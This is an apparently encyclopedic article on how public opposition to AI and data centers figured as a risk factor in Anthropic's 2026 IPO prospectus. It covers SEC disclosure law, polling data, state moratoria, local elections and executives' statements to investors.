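# Public backlash against AI in Anthropic's IPO prospectus

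## What a prospectus must say about risk

Anthropic, an American company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before an initial public offering (IPO) like this one, US law requires the company to publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks for potential investors. In August 2026, months before the prospectus came out, CNBC cited unnamed sources as saying that Anthropic would name public hostility to AI, and to the data centers that run it, as a key risk to its business. The rules for prospectuses give companies reasons to mention even risks they think unlikely, so including a risk does not necessarily mean that the company expects it to happen.

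### The company and its legal form

Anthropic was founded in 2021, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models that people use through subscriptions and businesses build into their own software. On its IPO website, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times that of a year earlier, and over 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 in twelve months.

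Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so Delaware law requires its directors to balance three things, which are listed on the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026): the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit. People who live beside a data center, or whose work Claude takes over, could plausibly count among those materially affected. But directors only have to balance these interests, and the wording doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

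Buyers in the IPO also got little say over how the directors strike that balance. They received Class A shares with one vote each, while a single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board. Shareholders who dislike how Anthropic handles a public dispute can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders. A PBC still owes investors the same account of its risks as any other company.

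### From confidential draft to first trade

To list its shares, a company first sends a draft registration statement, Form S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The prospectus is the main part of the form, and the draft can stay private for a time. Congress first allowed private drafts in 2012, for "emerging growth companies", whose revenue must be below a set limit. *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), an SEC staff policy, extended the option to every company that issues securities. Anthropic left the emerging-growth box on its S-1 blank, so it used the staff policy. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted its draft, saying this gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". The notice did not include a price or the number of shares.

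During the review, SEC staff read the draft and send comments, and the company replies with explanations and revisions. The staff check disclosure, not whether the shares are a good investment. Anthropic's cover page carries the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved the securities nor ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The SEC publishes the comment letters no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements*, a guide by the accounting firm BDO. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The letters may show whether the staff pressed the company to sharpen or cut any of its risk factors, the passages describing what could make the investment lose value.

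While the draft is still private, a company may hold testing-the-waters meetings to gauge large investors' interest before it formally markets its shares. The SEC opened these meetings to companies of every size in 2019. Large investors can therefore hear about a company's plans and worries before the public can read the draft. CNBC's August report came out while the draft was still private, so readers could not check the report against it.

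The private phase ends when the company files publicly. As a condition of private review, the company must confirm in a cover letter that it will publicly file the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show, the round of presentations in which executives and bankers market the shares. If it plans no road show, the deadline is 15 days before the date it wants the registration to take effect. Any passage the company softens during the review therefore becomes public in its original wording too. The waiting period gives ordinary buyers, journalists and critics about two weeks with the document before the selling begins.

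Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing of its S-1 on 26 October, 21 weeks after the draft, with the price range and the number of shares still blank. It launched the road show on 10 November, after the minimum 15 days, offering 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). A preliminary prospectus can change before the road show. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expected the company to add its third-quarter results in the same amendment as the price, since 26 days was too short to prepare full statements to the standard of an S-1.

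The price is set at the end of the road show, once the banks know how many shares investors want. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, five dollars above the top of the range, for an enlarged offering of 980 million shares. Trading on the Nasdaq exchange began the next day. By the closing on 20 November, the underwriters, the banks that buy the shares from the company and resell them, had used their full option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) reported a final count of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offering price. The risk factors had been public for 23 days when the price was set.

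### What Item 105 requires

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for what companies disclose outside their financial statements, governs those risk factors. The text, reprinted in the National Law Review, requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make its shares a "speculative or risky" purchase. The discussion must be organized logically under relevant headings, with a subheading that adequately describes each risk. The rule discourages including risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them must put them at the end under the caption "General Risk Factors". According to FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, the section must be in plain English and near the front of the prospectus, directly after the summary if there is one.

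Paragraph (b) of Item 105 adds that the company must concisely explain how each risk affects it or its shares. This is the demanding part for public hostility, because a statement that public opinion could turn against the company would fit almost any business. To meet the rule, an AI company would have to explain how hostility could harm it, by identifying which decisions opponents could influence, such as permits for data centers, and how a delay would affect the computing capacity on which its sales depend.

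In 2020, the SEC changed its rule on risk factors to ask for "material" factors instead of the "most significant" ones. It wanted companies to focus on risks that a reasonable investor would think important in deciding whether to buy. For events that may never happen, the usual test comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which balances the probability of the event against its magnitude. An unlikely event can therefore be material if the damage would be large enough. For example, a nationwide halt to building data centers might belong in the prospectus of a company that needs them to grow, even if such a halt is improbable.

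The SEC expected the 2020 wording to produce shorter sections with fewer generic risks. It also required companies whose risk discussion exceeds 15 pages to include a summary of no more than two pages, in bullets or numbered points, in the front part of the document. This requirement seems to have deterred few large companies from writing long sections. Anthropic's runs to about 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

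The SEC proposed many rule changes in the two years before the IPO but had not changed Item 105, so Anthropic wrote those pages under the 2020 text. In March 2025 the SEC staff widened private review for other kinds of filing but, as the law firm Fried Frank (2025) noted, left the IPO process unchanged, including the 15-day condition. The staff repeated that condition when they extended private review to issuers of asset-backed securities, a change that Deloitte's *SEC Extends Draft Registration Statement Accommodations to Certain Issuers of Asset-Backed Securities* (2026) reported in September, weeks before Anthropic filed.

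The SEC had not yet adopted its larger planned changes. In January 2026 it announced a review of all of Regulation S-K, to cut what Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* describes as an avalanche of immaterial information. In May it proposed easier registered offerings and lighter reporting for most public companies, which Baker McKenzie's *SEC proposes significant public offering reforms* (2026) calls arguably the most substantial recalibration in a generation. Another proposal followed on 13 November, during Anthropic's road show, but it concerns executive pay, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that existing disclosure requirements remain in effect.

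### Liability for what a prospectus leaves out

A company that breaks Item 105 in an IPO can face lawsuits from buyers as well as a complaint from the regulator. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, codified in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets buyers sue if any part of the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the other statements from being misleading. Because Item 105 requires companies to discuss material risks, omitting one may be grounds for a lawsuit. The test applies to the document as it stood on the effective date, which for Anthropic was 18 November 2026. A danger that arose only afterwards does not count, but one that grew between the October filing and that date does,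 so a company has to keep its risk factors current through the road show.

The terms are unusually favorable to buyers. A buyer need not prove that the company meant to deceive, and usually need not show reliance on the false passage or even having read the prospectus. Only people who buy after the company has published earnings covering at least a year from the effective date must prove reliance. The possible defendants include everyone who signed the registration statement, every director, the underwriters, and accountants or other experts for the parts they certified. They can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statements. The company cannot use this defense. It is liable for a materially false passage or a missing required fact however careful it was, unless it can prove that the buyer already knew.

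Damages start from the fall in the share price. For example, someone who paid $83 for an Anthropic share in the offering and sold it for $60 before suing would start with a claim of $23. Someone who bought the share on the exchange at $100 and sold it for $60 would also start with $23, because the statute counts the purchase price only up to the offering price. The defendants can then reduce the claim by proving that part of the fall had other causes. If they prove that a general slump in technology stocks caused $15 of it, $8 remains. Total damages across the offering cannot exceed the $93.5 billion that investors paid, and no realistic case would approach that figure. Buyers must sue within one year of when they discovered the falsehood or omission, or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, and never more than three years after the offering.

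Section 12 of the same act also covers what executives say on a road show. A seller who misleads buyers through a prospectus or an oral communication may have to take back the shares and refund the price with interest, unless the seller can show that reasonable care would not have revealed the error.

In September 2025 the SEC decided to stop holding up the IPOs of companies whose charters or bylaws send shareholders' claims to private arbitration. Buyers of Anthropic's shares can still go to court, because Delaware, where the company is incorporated, had prohibited such clauses for federal securities claims that summer.

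A company and its lawyers would usually rather warn of a risk than defend leaving it out, even if managers privately think the risk is remote. Suppose Anthropic had written nothing about public opposition, several states then stopped the building of data centers, and the shares fell. Buyers would argue that the opposition was already visible in November 2026 and that Item 105 required the company to discuss it. A warning may put off some investors, and reporters and opponents can quote it, but it adds only a few paragraphs to a section that is already 90 pages long.

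In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins recalled that when the commission extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". They got "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". After 2020, many companies kept their long sections and simply put a summary on top. Atkins suggested a common list of risks that affect most businesses, which a company could refer to instead of writing its own. He also suggested a safe harbor that would protect companies from suits for failing to mention publicized events likely to affect most companies. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, doubted that a separate list would shorten anything, because companies rely on detailed warnings when they defend fraud claims and fear losing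 that defense.

Neither remedy would obviously cover hostility to AI and data centers, which affects a handful of companies far more than the rest. Anthropic would have had reason to write about this hostility even under the rules Atkins has in mind, so its inclusion among the risk factors is weak evidence that the company expects serious harm from it. A passage that describes particular events and how they could reduce revenue would be better evidence than one that says only that people might come to dislike the company.

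## Public opposition to AI and data centers before the report

By 21 August 2026, when CNBC's report appeared, voters in two Missouri cities had removed council members who supported data centers, New York had paused permits for new ones, and a national pollster had found three in four voters opposed to having one nearby. More Americans expected harm than good from AI itself, but that view hardly changed in months when opposition to data centers was rising fast.

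### What people told pollsters

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (May 2026) found, in a widely quoted result, that 71% of American adults opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Of those surveyed between 2 and 18 March, 48% were strongly opposed and 23% somewhat opposed, while only 7% were strongly in favor. Gallup modeled the question on one about nuclear power plants that it has used since 2001. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63%.

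Gallup's single reading cannot show a trend. Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap, asked registered voters the same question four times in twelve months, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In August 2025, 43% supported a data center near their home and 42% opposed one. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026 and about 70% in May. In the latest survey, from 8 to 13 August 2026, 75% were opposed, including 61% who were strongly opposed, according to Common Dreams. More than half of the year's rise came between February and May. The polling firm Embold Research reached 2,045 voters by text message in August 2026, and 4,118 in the May survey that Heatmap (2026) reported. The margins of error were about two points, so chance cannot explain the 33-point rise in opposition.

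Two other pollsters also found a steep rise in opposition when they repeated their question. *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), by Emerson College Polling, found that 63% of likely voters opposed data centers in or near their community, 21 points more than in an earlier Emerson poll. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, put opposition at 61% in early summer, up from 49% in February and March. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, put it at 65% in June.

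| Pollster | Fieldwork, 2026 | Respondents | Data center where? | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | US adults | in your area, for AI | 71% |
| National Security Institute | June | about 3,200 adults | in your local area, for AI | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | in your area | 61% |
| Emerson College Polling | 19–20 July | 1,100 likely voters | in or near your community | 63% |
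| Heatmap Pro, via NationofChange | 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters | near where you live | 75% |

Part of the spread in opposition comes from the answer choices. Annenberg let people choose "neither support nor oppose", and 25% did, whereas Gallup offered only degrees of favor and opposition. Opposition was lower still when the consultancy Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, asked about a data center as one of ten possible local projects. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that 46% opposed it and 26% supported it. It still ranked last of the ten, behind even a power plant, and 49% would rather leave nearby land empty than see a data center on it. Support varied less than opposition across the polls, from 14% in Annenberg's to about 27% in Gallup's and Emerson's.

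Wording also matters. In May the Napolitan News Service (2026) described a data center to 1,000 registered voters as a facility that powers high-speed internet for remote work, telehealth and streaming, without mentioning AI. Sixteen percent strongly favored one in their community, more than twice Gallup's share. A July poll by Politico and Public First specified a distance of three miles and found 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed, compared with 33% of Donald Trump's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. The other surveys show a smaller party gap. In Gallup's, 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed a local data center, and the parties differed mainly in how strongly they felt.

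State surveys found similar opposition. In early August, 57% of registered voters in Texas opposed a data center in their community and 30% supported one, according to the Texas Politics Project (2026). VanderHart (2026) reported that two-thirds of Oregon voters wanted a temporary halt to new AI data centers, and nearly 75% opposed the tax breaks that the state commonly grants them. The officials who decide on such projects seem to be aware of this opposition. In a University of Michigan survey of local governments, CLOSUP's *Residents support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*, 74% said that most of their residents would oppose a data center, and 2% expected support.

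### A data center nearby and AI in general

These figures don't measure how many Americans dislike AI, because people asked about a local data center have to weigh noise, water, electricity and land in their own town against benefits that go mostly to people elsewhere. Someone who uses Claude every day can oppose a data center nearby, and someone who distrusts AI can support one because the town needs the tax revenue.

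The Annenberg survey asked the same people about data centers and about AI in general. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, while the share expecting AI to have a bad effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Another 18% expected a good effect and 35% an equal mix of good and bad. In both rounds, about two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Asked about 13 areas of life, people expected more good than harm only in medical research. They were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69% expected harm and 6% expected improvement, and employment also ranked near the bottom.

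Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Opposition to a local data center differed much less, at 64% among non-users and 60% among the heaviest users. Gaining more users might therefore improve AI's reputation without making data centers easier to build.

Two studies appear to disagree on whether Americans judge data centers differently from other industrial projects. In a randomized experiment, University of Virginia researchers compared reactions to data centers with reactions to warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. People judged the other facilities on their own merits, but their reactions to a proposed data center reflected their views of the AI industry as a whole, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (October 2026). For an earlier Harvard study,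 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in November 2025 about four kinds of project. Respondents judged data centers "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby", the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere said in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57.

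These findings can be reconciled. The Harvard survey took place when the public was still evenly split, and data centers may have become a symbol since then. People can also resent AI companies and how they do business without changing their forecast of how the technology will affect the country, and the Annenberg survey measured only that forecast.

Direct experience explains little of the opposition to data centers. Only 8% of Americans know they live near one, and 23% think they might, Fortune (2026) reported in June. An April Pew Research Center poll found that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on people's views, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Most opponents are reacting to what they have heard or what they fear. Better information might therefore shift their opinions back, but a company cannot expect to escape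 the opposition by moving to a county that has never had a data center.

### Projects blocked or delayed

The most quoted measure of the opposition's effect comes from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* reports that local opposition, moratoria or lawsuits blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of projects in 2025, counting only projects whose value was public. The same page also gives $152 billion, without explaining the difference. Miquel Vila, the firm's lead researcher, told Egan (2026), in *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States*, that the larger figure covers 48 projects, of which 31 were cancelled and 17 delayed. The firm had counted 15 such projects in 2024 and one in 2023.

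The $156 billion is not an accounting loss, because it counts a delayed project at full value even if the developer finishes it a year later. A developer turned away by one county may also build in the next, and some of the proposals might have failed anyway. The total also depends on a few very large plans, since the average is above $3 billion per project. Industrial Info Resources, a market research company, keeps a separate list of data centers that were due to start construction between 2025 and 2027. Egan reports that it contains 186 cancelled or delayed projects, nearly four times as many as in the $156 billion total, but worth only $97.7 billion. That list isn't limited to projects that met local opposition.

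Disputes over data centers grew in number and value in early 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects worth about $130 billion in three months, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Heatmap counted only about 25 cancellations due to local opposition in the same quarter. The two counts are compatible if most of the 75 were delays, which are less serious for a developer but still costly for a company waiting for computing capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

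Opposition was also only one cause of construction delays. As many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays, according to a February report by the data firm Sightline Climate, summarized in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The causes included power constraints and shortages of grid equipment, though capacity additions had set a record in 2025. Also in February, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, judged aging grids and slow connections a far greater risk to the build-out than hostile residents. They wrote before the steepest part of the rise in the Heatmap polls and before any state had stopped issuing permits.

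### Votes, vetoes and permits

According to Data Center Watch, data centers had already influenced elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in 2025. Two Missouri cities, Festus and Independence, held local elections on 7 April 2026. KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026) reports that all four Festus council members seeking re-election lost to candidates who had campaigned against a $6 billion data center, a week after the council approved rules for it. One of the four, Brian Wehner, had voted against the latest ordinance, though the council had approved the earlier steps unanimously. In Independence, the council had granted more than $6 billion in tax breaks to Nebius, a company building what it calls an "AI-factory". Two of the five members who voted for the deal were on the ballot, and both lost.

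The new mayor of Independence, Kevin King, had also publicly supported the data center, according to KCUR's *After these Independence councilmembers supported an AI data center, voters ousted them* (2026). But he had signed a petition to put its tax breaks to a public vote, which the city refused to hold. In the February primary, before the council voted on the deal, King trailed Bridget McCandless, one of the five, by 17 points. In April he won by more than 20. Voters seem to have punished the council for how it handled the deal at least as much as for the deal itself.

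Maine came close to enacting the first statewide moratorium in the same month. Its bill, LD 307, would have banned data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027 (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on 24 April. She called a moratorium "appropriate" and objected only that the bill did not exempt a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in Jay, where the town wanted it (Maine Governor's Office, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). Mills also signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives. The House had passed the bill by 79 votes to 62, The Maine Monitor reported, but its 72 to 65 vote to override the veto on 29 April fell 20 votes short of the required two-thirds. Data Center Watch's statement that Maine came "within one House vote" of a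 ban is therefore misleading.

New York went further on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed what Izaguirre (2026) called the country's first statewide moratorium on the largest data centers. The order directs the state's environmental agency to pause discretionary permits for building or expanding them while it writes new rules. Hochul's office said the pause would last up to a year, but the order contains no such limit, as the law firm Jones Day pointed out in *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

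Republican-led Texas followed within three weeks with a milder measure. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and grid operator to stop approving data centers until they had audited every one seeking a connection, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). Some local governments in Texas had already acted on their own. Hill County passed the state's first moratorium in May and withdrew it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt a moratorium. By August, more than 530 counties and municipalities across the country had restricted or banned data centers, according to Heatmap Pro.

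Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, set conditions on new data centers instead of pausing them. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), which he signed on 18 August, applies to data centers that need more than 25 megawatts, which is all but the smallest. Developers must have every local approval before the state issues a permit. Those that sign a binding agreement to follow the governor's standards then receive each state permit as soon as its application is ready. Those that refuse must complete all their applications before the state grants any permits. They also lose a sales tax exemption, which would otherwise cost the state over $2 billion by mid-2031, according to *What Shapiro's new data center order does* (Meyer, 2026). The sales tax rate is 6%. The standards include supplying the site's own electricity, with 10% coming from in-state clean sources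 at first and 32% by 2035.

Florida held its primaries on the same day, and Williams (2026), in *Data center opposition faces newest test in Florida’s primary elections*, called them the movement's first major test. James Fishback, who campaigned for the Republican nomination for governor on opposition to data centers, lost to Byron Donalds, whom Trump had endorsed. No Florida candidate had received more money from the data center industry than Donalds, according to News From The States (2026). But Brown (2026), in *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water*, reported that in July Donalds had proposed a federal law requiring data centers to get all their power and water from private sources. The Democratic winner, David Jolly, wanted a moratorium. Roher (2026), in *Donalds, Jolly win governor primaries, will face off in general election*, described both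 as clear victors. Florida Republicans did not make opposition to data centers their deciding issue, but the candidate they nominated still wanted conditions on the industry.

### Protests and a shooting

Most of the pressure on these officials came from petitions, crowded hearings and campaigning. Egan reported in April that Change.org petitions against data centers had collected more than 400,000 signatures. Protesters were rallying in dozens of states by summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Opponents also held a nationwide day of protest before the Florida primaries.

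Egan, citing *The Washington Post*, wrote that in the week of 6 April someone shot at the home of an Indiana politician who had supported data centers, and left a note reading "No Data Centers" under the doormat. This was a single attack, so it is weak evidence about the wider movement.

### Why residents object

Residents oppose data centers for many reasons, and the ranking of those reasons depends on how pollsters ask. When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain in their own words, half mentioned data centers' use of resources, with water and energy at 18% each. Another 16% named pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share worried about costs, including higher utility bills. Most of the rest objected to AI itself. When Public First (2026) made people choose between features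 of a data center, water use mattered most, ahead of the number of permanent jobs.

Environmental worry seems to be a stronger motive for opposing data centers than higher electricity bills, though bills get much of the political attention. In Gallup's March survey, 78% of people who worried about the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who did not, a gap of 26 points. The gap was 8 points between people who worried about the cost and supply of energy and those who did not.

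Ansolabehere's analysis also gives electricity prices a smaller role. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them, but about half of that difference disappeared once Ansolabehere accounted for their views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Perceived quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. However, people who already dislike a project will tend to say it would make their town a worse place to live, so their answers about quality of life may partly reflect their opinion of the project rather than explain it.

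Distrust is common in the local disputes, though surveys rarely measure it. The winners in Festus campaigned on transparency, and opponents there often cited a records request showing that city officials had called them "uneducated". Shapiro accused technology companies of "bullying our neighbors", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Josh Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development in Pennsylvania* (2026). His order bars state agencies under the governor from signing non-disclosure agreements about data centers. Speculative proposals make the distrust worse. More than 100 data centers were reportedly planned in Pennsylvania, but the state had received permit applications for only 20, so many towns were fighting over buildings that developers may never have intended to finish.

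### What supporters reply

Residents have a case that data centers raise electricity costs, and the industry no longer fully disputes it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined 130 transmission projects that regulators approved in 2024 in seven states of the PJM grid, which serves Pennsylvania and its neighbors. The projects cost about $4.3 billion and served only to connect private data centers. NationofChange reports that over 95% of the cost went onto all customers' bills. Shapiro's order cites a finding by the grid's independent monitor that data centers were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of PJM's last four auctions for generating capacity.

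The usual reply is that the companies will pay. Seven of the largest AI companies have signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge to cover the power plants and grid upgrades they need, but the pledge is not binding, according to the Pennsylvania order. Donalds told the Associated Press that developers are "more than willing" to pick up utility costs, though Florida had already made such payments compulsory in May. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the companies were willing to pay because they feared being "run out of town or banned". If Fisher is right, opposition was raising the cost of computing capacity even in places where nobody had blocked a project.

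Supporters say the public is misinformed about data centers' water use. The Rainey Center, an advocacy group, told voters that modern data centers recycle their water and can reuse it for up to a decade, and reported a net gain in support of 31 points. That shows people will change their answer after hearing one favorable claim, but in a real dispute they would also hear from opponents. The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center*, an opinion piece, cites Loudoun County in Virginia, which has long had the largest concentration of data centers and is one of the country's wealthiest counties. Its wealth suggests that data centers and prosperity can coexist, but does not show that a poorer town would get the same result.

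Jobs and taxes are the supporters' strongest arguments, since most people already accept part of the case. In the Harvard survey, nearly two-thirds expected a data center to create long-term jobs, and 55% of the supporters in Gallup's April survey gave jobs as a reason. The Jay project is an example of what a town might gain: more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent ones and new property tax revenue, in a place where the closed mill had provided about 22% of the tax base. The investment comes to roughly $5.5 million for each permanent job. Most of the jobs are in construction, so construction unions have been among the industry's allies. Sean McGarvey, the president of North America's Building Trades Unions, argued in a statement published by the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026) that communities do not have to choose between such careers and environmental safeguards.

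The tax revenue a town or state receives from a data center depends on the tax breaks it grants. The administrator of Festus called the data center's revenue a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. In Independence, Jared Fears, who lost a council seat over the Nebius deal, said the city would benefit for many years. But the watchdog group Good Jobs First cites estimates that tax breaks for data centers cost Georgia $2.5 billion, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion in one year.

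Supporters also argue that data centers serve the national interest, with less success. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) found that 54% of 2,585 registered voters surveyed in June said more data centers were not worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% said they were important for national security and competition with China.

The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, or 4% of the price of the Festus project. Hypothetical offers are easy to accept, so the amount needed in practice may be higher. Of those asked, 22% would accept only a payment above $1 million, and others said no sum would win their support.

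## What was reported in August 2026, and Anthropic's plan for the backlash

By August 2026, investors were asking Anthropic how opposition to data centers might affect its growth. The prospectus was still private, so the public learned of these conversations only through reporters' unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the company was telling investors how it hoped to improve the public mood. CNBC then reported on 21 August that the prospectus would list hostility to AI and data centers as a risk.

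### What executives told investors

The Journal's article, as republished by the business news site The Currency, opened with Anthropic meeting potential investors "to shore up confidence". The company was offering assurances about its growth, along with "strategies it expects will help address a growing public backlash against AI". Investors had become more critical because of cheap Chinese models, tension with the Trump administration and resistance to data centers across the country.

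The fullest retelling is in Chinese, 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic最快9月上市 向投资者淡化模型竞争等挑战* (2026). It appeared late in the morning of 11 August in Beijing, when it was still 10 August in New York, so accounts of the Journal's article give both dates. According to this retelling, investors had pressed executives for weeks on how each of these problems could affect growth. The executives played down Chinese competition and said the company was concentrating on the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the same case in public, arguing that most users want the most intelligent system available and that Chinese models usually trail the best ones by at least a few months.

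Spending data gave investors some reason to doubt this. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* cited figures from 70,000 companies showing that Fable 5, then Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, had leveled off at about 11% of business spending on the company's tools. The cheaper Opus 5, released in late July, had overtaken it within weeks. Customers who choose a cheaper model are watching their budgets and may not object to AI, so this threat to revenue was separate from the public backlash, though investors raised both in the same meetings.

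凤凰网 reports only one measure to address the backlash. Anthropic told some of the investors that it planned to do more in health care and biology, and that it thought this would ease some of the negative feeling about AI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism* gives the same account and calls health care "one of the strategies" the company was presenting. The only other strategy it describes is the answer to Chinese competition. Anthropic may have told investors about other measures, but neither retelling mentions money for towns near data centers, help with electricity bills or support for workers who lose their jobs.

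Both accounts rely on the Journal's unnamed sources, and Anthropic did not immediately reply when PYMNTS asked for comment. 凤凰网 also reports that the company had not announced specific pricing or timing, but it is unclear whether this refers to the share sale or the health care work.

### Amodei's explanation of the backlash

A few days later, on 15 August, Amodei rejected critics' argument that his warnings about mass job losses and concentrated power were turning people against AI. He did so on social media, in remarks that Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) called rare. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026) reported that he was responding to the investor Gavin Baker.

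Amodei accepted that AI is unpopular and considered this a serious problem. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Amodei called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to cheat them. In his view, the causes of this distrust go back decades and AI is only the latest case.

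The polls give this explanation some support. Most of the reasons that opponents of local data centers gave Gallup have little to do with an executive's forecasts, and distrust was common in the disputes in Missouri and Pennsylvania. But people who object to AI itself, or who fear for their jobs, may well have heard such warnings from the industry. None of the pollsters asked where those fears came from, so Baker could still be right.

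The dispute also mattered for the prospectus, because Amodei's public positions are a business risk if they make him enemies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the version published in October warned of "political backlash" over the company's stance on AI safety.

*Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also conceded part of the public's case, saying that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered. Some people had urged Anthropic to run what Amodei called a "glitzy marketing campaign". He doubted that it would win back trust, since the promise that AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people think is deceptive. He argued that "actually curing cancer" and other diseases would work.

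His other proposal was a central regulator for AI modeled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. About two-thirds of Americans in the Annenberg survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a complaint that health care does not address. But a regulator like FINRA may not satisfy them, because FINRA is a private organization funded by the firms it regulates. People who distrust both companies and government could see a similar body for AI as the industry policing itself.

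### What CNBC reported

On 21 August, CNBC published "Anthropic IPO filing will show AI backlash as a risk factor, sources say", which the user newsomix9xl (2026) linked in a Hacker News thread the next day. *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*, by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is the most detailed retelling. According to people familiar with the matter, Anthropic had been holding testing-the-waters meetings with bankers and investors in San Francisco. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, repeatedly faced questions about competition, pressure on profit margins from open-source models (which anyone can download and run), and what would happen if data center construction slowed.

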